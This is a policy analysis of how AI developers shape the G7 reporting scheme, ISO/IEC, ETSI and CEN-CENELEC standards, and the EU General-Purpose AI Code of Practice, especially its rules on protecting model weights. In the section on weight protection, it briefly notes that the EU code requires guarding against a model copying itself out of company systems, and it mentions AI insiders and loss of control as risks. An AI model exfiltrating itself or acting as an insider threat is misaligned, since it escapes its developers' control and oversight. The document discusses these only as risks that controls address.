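The case against relying on these reports begins with the developers' influence on their content. Developers promised certain measures in 2023, the G7 put similar measures into a code, and the OECD, with advice from some of the same developers, turned the code into questions. The developers then reported that they were taking the measures. One of the framework's official purposes is to identify and spread good practices, and the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* presents the reports as a worldwide "benchmark for responsible AI". If a standards body later looks to the reports for a consensus on how to protect model weights, it will find largely what the biggest companies were already doing. The reports would not include a measure that none of those companies had adopted, even if the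 public badly needed it.

The OECD argues that the reports give policymakers and the public "unprecedented insight" into the industry. This is plausible for some of the companies. Few governments had any organised account of how a Japanese telecoms operator or a Romanian micro-business managed AI risks, and officials can now read what both have reported. Norms drawn from current practice can also be useful when practice varies a lot, because they give weaker companies a standard to meet. A company that publishes a false statement under its own name and attests that it is true is in a worse position than one that stayed silent.

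The reply is weaker for frontier developers, because much of what they filed pointed to system cards, safety policies and web pages that were already public. Governments have also begun to get similar material by law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and Anthropic cites that law as a reason for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers weight security. Meta and xAI have filed nothing with the OECD, so the G7 scheme has given governments no evidence about two of the largest American developers.

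It is also unclear what governments do with the reports. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* criticised the scheme for gathering information without any specific mechanism for aligning countries' policies, and proposed adding an evaluation process. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI, and that developers would benefit from knowing whether policymakers use their answers. The G7 has so far used the framework mainly as a point of reference, commending it in May and listing it again in October. No G7 text ties a decision about any company to what that company reported.

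The objection about norms is strongest for the security of model weights, because outsiders cannot see for themselves whether common defences against theft are good enough, as they can with many other practices, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The companies' answers do not include the evidence an official would need to judge those defences. The G7 could get some of that evidence without a new institution or law by asking the OECD to use its existing power to request non-public information, starting with the audits that companies already pay for.

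## How do developers take part in technical standards bodies?

Developers take part in ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, the standards bodies that the G7's French chair named in October 2026. ETSI admits companies as members, but at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC only national bodies can vote, so a company has to work through one or more of them. A company usually has the most influence early, when a first draft is needed, and large companies with staff in many countries are best placed to supply one. The standards discussed here mostly concern AI security in the narrow sense.

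### From proposal to publication at ISO/IEC

ISO and IEC are international organisations made up of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. They write standards for information technology through a joint committee. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, handles AI, and another, SC 27, handles information security. A standard usually takes two to three years and goes through five stages:

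1. **Proposal.** A national body or an existing committee proposes the work. A company has to persuade one of them to do so. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and in a large committee such as SC 42 at least five must promise to send experts. The proposer nominates a project leader and usually attaches an outline or a draft, which a company can supply.
2. **Drafting.** National bodies nominate experts to a working group, where the experts speak for themselves and not for their countries. An editor keeps the text. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges when it has reached consensus.
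3. **Committee comments.** National bodies comment on the draft and normally propose replacement wording. Any company on a national committee can write comments for that committee to adopt.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final vote and publication.** National bodies have eight weeks to vote yes or no, and can no longer negotiate technical changes. ISO and IEC can skip this vote if the enquiry went well.

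Each country has one vote, so a company with offices in ten countries can join ten national committees and make the same case in each. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years in standards work, described this strategy in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. He said that if he were a large company, he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere". He added that a working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, which everyone else then has to amend.

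Company employees also hold many of the official roles. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia were among the working group convenors. It found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to the EU's work, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. An editor cannot overrule the group, but experts often agree on an idea but not on how to word it, and they then discuss the editor's wording.

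SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the AI management standard that Google cited in its report to the OECD. SC 27 does the more specific work on attacks. Its draft ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems and had reached the enquiry stage by 2025. The draft is guidance, so a company could not fail an audit against it. A good deal of it came from outside the large developers. The AI Exchange, a volunteer project at the software security non-profit OWASP, says it contributed 70 pages.

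### Access at CEN-CENELEC and ETSI

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC and work in much the same way. ETSI, which began as a telecommunications body, lets companies join directly. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, according to an ETSI leaflet (2026).

| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | ETSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a company takes part | Through national committees | Through national committees | As a member |
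| Who approves a standard | National bodies, with one vote each | National bodies, with votes weighted by country size | Members approve technical specifications; national bodies approve European Standards |
| What countries must do with it | Nothing | Adopt it unchanged and withdraw conflicting national standards | The same, for a European Standard |
| Price of the text | Usually sold | Usually sold | Free |

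Companies can be members of ETSI themselves, so they can propose work, submit a draft and defend it in the committee without first persuading anyone in a national body. Members try to reach consensus, but if they have to vote, companies with higher turnover, which pay higher fees, have more votes. When ETSI set up its first group on securing AI, it announced a chair from the British telecoms company BT and vice-chairs from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Huawei (ETSI, 2020).

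The EU has tried to limit this kind of influence. Since a 2022 change in the law, only national bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the European Commission has requested. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, but not ETSI, for standards for the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

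### From a British code to a European standard

The standard now called EN 304 223 began as government guidance. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors, along with universities and research institutes, but do not record what each contributor suggested.

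Britain's technology ministry used the guidelines to draft a voluntary code of 12 principles and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It planned to take the finished code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The consultation received 123 responses, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), and 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the main question supported the plan.

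That figure gives an individual the same weight as a trade association, and about a third of the responses came from individuals. In its slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC counted ten responses from industry and trade associations. One of these associations, techUK (2024), was much less keen than the total suggests, reporting that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Among organisations asked about cost, 62% expected the requirements to affect them financially or otherwise, but very few gave figures.

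The ministry published the final code on 31 January 2025, with a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. In standards language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the consultation moved provisions in both directions:

- **Testing became weaker.** Some respondents found four provisions on testing too prescriptive and pointed out that no agreed international framework for red-teaming existed. The ministry cut them to two.
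- **Recovery became weaker.** Being able to restore a system to a known good state went from "shall" to "should".
- **Checks on authenticity became stronger.** Publishing cryptographic hashes, which work like digital fingerprints for files, went from "should" to "shall".
- **Model weights gained a provision of their own.** The ministry added a requirement on confidential weights and training data.

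A minority of respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately. The ministry declined, citing support for its own plan. It did not identify the respondents, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers or a university asked for the weaker testing rules.

The government preferred ETSI to other bodies because ETSI "enables industry to have a key role", publishes its standards free and usually works fast, as it did in this case. Its technical specification of April 2025 has 13 principles and 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). Between 8 September and 8 December, national bodies considered a version for adoption as a European Standard, and ETSI adopted it on the last day. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard.

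Three provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) give an idea of how demanding it is:

- Where model weights or training data could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place".
- Developers shall release hashes for the model components that they supply to others, so that a customer can check that nobody has altered them.
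- Developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems should use independent security testers with relevant skills.

An auditor can easily check whether a developer has published hashes. The provision on weights is much harder to fail, because ETSI did not define "proportionate" or specify which attackers the protections should stop. Under another provision, organisations that deploy AI are to choose their controls with regard to cost and in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk could comply with fewer controls.

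All three provisions appear word for word in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). ETSI and the national bodies gave them a higher status without changing them. A developer that wanted different wording on weights had its best chance in 2024, while the ministry was still rewriting the code, and little chance once the text reached a vote.

The developers' most visible contribution is a set of documents that the drafters consulted. ETSI lists Google's Secure AI Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software and documents from Cisco and Amazon, alongside many from governments and non-profits. The British code also cites Microsoft and Deloitte, which ETSI's list omits. A citation is weak evidence of influence, because the drafters may have thought a document relevant without taking anything from it. Nobody has to follow the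 cited documents to meet the standard.

The accompanying guide may matter as much as the standard, because a small company that wants to know what "proportionate" means will probably look there. The British government commissioned the guide from Kainos, an IT company, and John Sotiropoulos of OWASP led the work. Officials reviewed each version before the government submitted it to ETSI.

The NCSC had hoped that turning the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, would align it with the AI Act. But Cadzow (2025), the chair of ETSI's AI security committee, noted that the Commission had not invited ETSI to write standards for the Act. Meeting EN 304 223 therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

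### Drafts from industry groups and governments

Companies also prepare material together before it reaches a standards body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on how its members test and secure their models, including one on basic security practices in 2024. It is not a standards body, but a member's employee can offer one of its papers to a national committee or to ETSI as a starting text that several large competitors already accept.

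The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in July 2024, has a more direct route to international standards. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were its leading sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI were also among the founders. Its working groups cover subjects such as AI software supply chains and the security of AI agents. The coalition belongs to OASIS, a consortium that publishes technical standards and can submit finished specifications to ISO and IEC for a vote. OASIS did this with the OpenDocument office format, which became an international standard in 2006. Specifications submitted this way skip the early drafting stages, so national bodies first see them when they are nearly complete.

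EN 304 223 from ETSI cites neither group, but it does cite Google's Secure AI Framework, and Google gave the coalition material from that framework in 2025. One company's policy can therefore return to a committee as the shared position of an industry group. This can be useful, because other companies have had a chance to correct the text. But its origin is also harder to trace, and a delegate who would have questioned a Google document may be less wary of one from a coalition.

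Governments write shared drafts too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group credited Germany and Italy, but no company, with negotiating its minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials, which came out in mid-May 2026. Industry's part is easier to see in the file formats that suppliers use to exchange such inventories. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, both had fields for AI models by 2024, and company engineers help maintain them. If a format has no field for an item on the G7's list, that item will be harder for suppliers to report and for customers to check automatically.

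The working group also suggested that countries look to international standards on AI security, including those still in development, for a common approach to protecting models. The companies sit on the committees that develop these standards.

### The EU committee on AI Act standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The request covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, but not the Act's separate cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice for that duty.

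JTC 21's security draft, prEN 18282, covers organisational and technical measures to protect high-risk systems throughout their life, according to CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). National bodies opened a public enquiry on the draft on 15 May 2026 and closed it in mid-July. The committee then has to deal with the comments before a final decision, and the Commission has to assess the result. Even if the Commission accepts the standard, it will not specify how well the AI Act requires a frontier developer to guard its weights, unless the developer also sells a high-risk system.

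A draft standard on quality management was further ahead. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that countries had 12 weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on it, while 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment but not vote. The Commission had wanted the whole set of standards in 2025, but by February 2026 it had accepted none of them.

Part of the delay came from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which held up work on quality management for over a year. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard to make it the EU's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at ISO/IEC and also edited the European project, which may have helped to prolong the dispute. Other experts objected that the standard covered how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates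 products. The Commission eventually ruled it unsuitable because ISO/IEC defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

The technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 to save time, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Together, these postponed some new projects, let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication straight after a favourable enquiry, without a separate formal vote. The changes favour people who are already active in the committee. They also make the enquiry more important for everyone else, because it may be the last chance to object.

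### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was in the room. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues had tagged or who appeared in online profiles. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
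| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% for corporate interests counts consultants as corporate. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and some may work for Microsoft and others for a hospital or a government, so the true share in this sample could be anywhere from 38% to 55%. The sample was also incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200, and the investigators could not confirm everyone's claim to be a member. They saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertised their membership, but a consultant looking for clients has a stronger reason to mention it on LinkedIn than a civil servant does.

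More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one representative. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. The investigators did not name anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. On this evidence, the AI developers with a strong presence are the older technology companies that have worked on standards for decades, while the newer laboratories contribute mainly through published documents and industry groups.

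The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry made up the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later, the Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

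The two counts may be compatible. A self-employed consultant could count as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a corporate representative in the LinkedIn study. People may also have joined or left between the two. The questionnaire results are on a platform that only committee members can open, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how the task group classified them.

CEN and CENELEC did not give a count of their own in their reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry. They said their rules keep working documents confidential but open each finished draft to public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

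Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the subject and at most five write the standards. Another expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then realising they all had the same line manager.

Membership of the national committees matters more for the votes, and a few committees publish their member lists. Industry holds more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society holds 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can choose how hard to argue for it and when to give way.

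The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the standards properly before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer, and each consultant's clients, would settle most of the argument over numbers. The Commission has resisted copying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

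### The cost of taking part

A large company can afford a seat on a committee much more easily than almost anyone else can. A participant usually pays a fee to a national body, travels at their own expense and spends many working days reading drafts. A start-up with ten employees would have to give up a large part of one engineer's time to get one voice in one national committee. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to gain access to the documents.

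EU law recognises one organisation each to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standards work. These organisations can help draft standards but cannot vote. The Commission gives them annual grants that average €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for workers. The grants have to cover standards work in every industry, not just AI, and the Commission says they offset most of the organisations' costs.

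The money has given the four organisations some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend international meetings at ISO/IEC, and following a subject both there and in Europe would roughly double their work, whereas a company like Microsoft can send people to both.

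The public enquiry is the cheapest way for a developer to take part. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without joining the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). A copy of the security draft costs at least €149.80, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), but commenters can often read a draft free on a national body's website. By the time of the enquiry, however, the working group has usually spent years on the structure and definitions, so a newcomer is more likely to get a sentence changed than the overall approach.

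The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission, rather than the standards bodies, should take charge of standards on the most contested subjects by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make a public authority answerable for decisions about people's rights. It would suit questions such as how much bias a hiring system may have better than questions such as how to store model weights, on which officials would still need advice from the developers' engineers. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

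## What evidence shows that company input changes the final text?

Company employees edit drafts and lead delegations in the standards bodies, but this does not prove that the finished standards would have been different without them. The best-documented case is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Companies asked the drafters for several changes and got some of them. The drafters also removed the only named level of protection for model weights from the final version, but the evidence that companies caused this is circumstantial.

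### Four ways to look for influence

Researchers can compare a company's requests with the changes in the next draft. This shows which came first, so it can rule a company out if the change came before its request. But, as with the G7 texts, it cannot show what caused the change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish regulatory capture. It also notes that computational studies of large numbers of comments on US rules have found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained.

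Officials can also acknowledge input without changing the text in response. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love attributed to agencies trying to make their rules easier to defend in court.

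Leaked or released documents show what a company asked for in private, sometimes in wording that a researcher can search for in later drafts. They do not show how officials reacted, and leakers choose which documents to leak. Some papers become public by law. For example, the German parliament's lobby register holds the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by model providers that is marked "confidential".

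In interviews, people who attended the drafting meetings can describe pressure that left no written record and explain why a clause changed. But they have their own interests, and readers cannot check anonymous accounts.

Meeting counts measure companies' access to officials, not their effect on the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. But officials can refuse what a company asks for, and they may meet more often with the companies a rule affects when they are about to tighten it.

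The most convincing evidence is a drafter's public statement that a company's request led to a specific change. In August 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener amended his AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said he had accepted changes that Anthropic proposed. One of them removed the state attorney general's power to sue a developer for poor safety practices before a catastrophe happened. The governor later vetoed the bill. Drafters of international texts rarely explain changes this way.

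### Lobbying on the AI Act

The EU code followed an earlier dispute over the AI Act itself. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. That month the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act that did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. This was the outcome OpenAI wanted, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the suppliers of such models, so the paper cannot establish whose arguments influenced the text.

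In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had campaigned against binding rules. The following month, the EU institutions agreed on binding duties in general terms and left the detail to a voluntary code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, described most of the binding obligations as "severely watered down".

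Whether that is fair depends on the starting point. The final duties were looser than Parliament had wanted, but the Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Mistral and its allies failed to keep binding rules out of the Act. They and the other developers could then try to influence what the rules would mean in practice.

### How the experts drafted the EU code

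The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, chose 13 academics and other experts to chair the drafting groups, and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They worked through several rounds of written comments, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025):

| Stage | Date | Written responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening consultation | Closed in September 2024 | 427 |
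| First draft | November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Comments due by 30 March |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None invited |

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to them. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, they could not unmute themselves or post comments. The organisers had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigators' sources said the minutes never arrived. Civil society groups got a workshop after the third draft, when the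 organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant from the rights group Article 19.

Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true of the number of participants, since about a thousand people and organisations had signed up, but developers had much more access to the drafters through closed meetings.

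The companies' access apparently increased towards the end. On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which makes the claim more credible, but the article is an opinion piece and does not identify its sources.

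The companies also had leverage because the code was voluntary. If the main developers had refused to sign, the Commission would have had little to show for ten months of work. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its bargaining position, because it could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures, and developers that wanted to sell in Europe would have to comply with the Act anyway.

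When the general-purpose AI code of practice came out, the European Commission presented the companies' involvement as a reason to sign. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon, IBM and Cohere signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the protection of weights, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. But Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, as Nemitz and Oueslati noted, so its refusal is weak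 evidence of what it thought of the wording published in July.

### The clearest match between a request and a change

The best evidence of company influence on the code concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the drafters to move it to the optional list. In the third draft, the drafters did so. The final code requires signatories to assess four named risks, and discrimination is not one of them:

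- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Google and Microsoft made a specific request before the change, and the result matched it. The investigators also inferred from the identical wording that the two companies had coordinated their positions. They may have coordinated directly, or both may have copied a paper from a shared trade association. However, the drafters may have had a legal reason to make the change even without the request. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate on a large scale, so such discrimination arguably falls outside the definition.

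The third draft replaced several firm copyright duties with "reasonable efforts" after companies complained that the earlier wording reversed the burden of proof. A non-profit representative told the investigators that companies had also resisted outside evaluation of their models, though much less strongly than the copyright rules. The final code still requires independent external evaluation before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

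### What happened to the protection level for model weights

The second draft tied the protection of weights to a scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. The scale runs from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.

| Version | Required level of protection | Attackers |
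| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | In proportion to the risk; the drafters asked which standards should apply | Insiders; no others specified |
| Second draft | "In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark"; SL4 or above encouraged for developers that expect attacks by states | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders |
| Third draft | "At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", with higher goals under the detailed measures | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders |
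| Final code | A "Security Goal" that each company sets for itself | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other "expected" attackers, with no minimum level of resources |

The drafters introduced a named security level in December 2024, kept it in March 2025 with slightly more room for alternatives, and dropped it in July. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance. It requires companies to tell the AI Office how far their defences align with such guidance. Companies must plan for outsiders who do not work for a state, but they can decide how skilled and well funded to assume those outsiders are.

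Samwald and colleagues still kept most of the practical measures from the second draft, including a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff, and they made some measures stricter. Companies must now check at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights, whereas the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called only for regular audits. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of their systems. A company that replaces one of the listed measures must explain to the AI Office how its alternative achieves the same aim. Companies must also report any theft of the weights within days, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

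Other parts became looser. The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, whereas the final code requires outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The earlier drafts also covered unreleased algorithmic insights, which can be worth stealing on their own, but the final commitment covers only models and their physical infrastructure. The final code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

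Companies had asked for a less prescriptive code, which may have led to the removal of SL3. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German register, called the draft rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that the industry still had serious concerns about the third draft. At least one developer had a specific reason to dislike an SL3 minimum, which was stricter than its own policy. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended only SL2 for models that could help a poorly resourced group with biological weapons.

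But other explanations are plausible. In the final version, the drafters returned to the AI Act's phrase, "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", perhaps because the Commission's lawyers doubted that a voluntary code could demand more. Auditors might also have struggled to decide whether a company had reached SL3, because RAND is not a formal standards body and did not design its scale for certification. The drafters had expected objections, writing in December that they "anticipate feedback on this level of security mitigation".

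The lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory described concern discrimination and copyright, not the security of model weights. The group published its findings in April 2025, while SL3 was still in the draft. To connect the change to a company, a researcher would need the comments on the third draft, the minutes of the last provider workshops, or the unpublished versions from between March and July. The final code lacks the short notes that the chairs had added to the second draft to explain why they changed each commitment.

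### Weight protection from 2023 to 2026

The EU drafts look unusual beside the other texts that developers helped to write or agreed to follow.

| Text | Wording on protecting weights | How specific it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property; limit access to people whose jobs require it | Insider threats named; no level of protection |
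| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Keep weights in a secure environment with limited access | "Robust" controls, appropriate to the risks |
| EU code, third draft, March 2025 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | A named level |
| EU code, final version, July 2025 | A goal set by the company, with a list of measures | Detailed measures; no named level |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | Countries could look to international standards for a common approach to protecting models | Leaves the level to standards bodies |
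| Paris Call, November 2026 | No clause on theft | None |

Officials wrote more specific texts for about two years, then less specific ones. The later decline is partly due to the type of document, since declarations usually leave such detail to standards bodies. The final EU code is still much more detailed than either of the 2023 texts. But the only clause that would have let an outsider compare two companies' defences on the same scale was removed, and none of the 2026 declarations restored it.

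### Research on the channels of influence

Comparing drafts is of little use if a company's influence came before the first one. Wei and colleagues studied this wider question in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry tries to influence regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States, and counted how many raised each channel:

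- **Agenda-setting** (15 of 17): steering which problems officials think about, and which solutions they consider.
- **Advocacy** (13): lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade.
- **Academic capture** (10): influencing research through funding and jobs.
- **Information management** (9): controlling what officials get to know.
- **Cultural capture through status** (7): benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious firms and founders.
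- **Media capture** (7): influencing how journalists cover AI.

The experts mostly worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The numbers are counts of how many of the 17 experts mentioned each channel. That is enough to list the channels, but not to measure how often companies use them or how well they work. The study's most useful finding for standards is that more experts mentioned agenda-setting than any other channel, because none of the four methods detects it well. If companies persuade officials that a security rule should be a list of flexible measures, the first draft will already reflect this, and comparing later drafts will show no change.

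Tran and colleagues tested one of these channels on a much larger scale. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal consultations and proposed rules related to AI, and used language models to extract the evidence that each commenter cited. Among comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Commenters of every type cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

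The study gives little support to the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone, but it does not rule out capture through other channels. A written comment is the most public way to approach an agency, and a company that can get a private meeting needs it least. The study also counted citations without tracing whether agencies changed their rules in response. Agencies may never cite a developer's most valuable evidence, such as the results of its internal tests.

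Other scholars disagree about which outcome to worry about. Yew and Judge, in work that Tran and colleagues cite, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns instead that lawmakers in a hurry to regulate will turn to the dominant companies for expertise and end up writing rules that serve those companies.

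### When company input made a text better

Some changes after consultation made the EU code easier to follow without weakening its requirements. The first draft's commitment on responsibility for risk assumed that a company had a separate board and executives. In the second draft, the chairs rewrote it to suit companies with other structures, including those that do not separate the two roles, and credited "stakeholder feedback" for the change. Some of that feedback probably came from developers, who would have had to assign the responsibilities.

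The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chairs added SL3 in response to requests for more concrete mitigations, but it does not identify who made the requests. They could have come from a developer with strong defences and a commercial reason to ask, or from an academic with no commercial interest.

Security companies also pushed for stricter rules. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, recommended such programmes to the drafters, along with simulated attacks and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* states that many of its recommendations are reflected in the final text. The text does include all three measures, which are good security practice and also services that HackerOne sells. The same caution applies as with Google and Microsoft,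 because all three measures were already in the December 2024 draft, so HackerOne's comments could have led to their inclusion only if they arrived before that draft.

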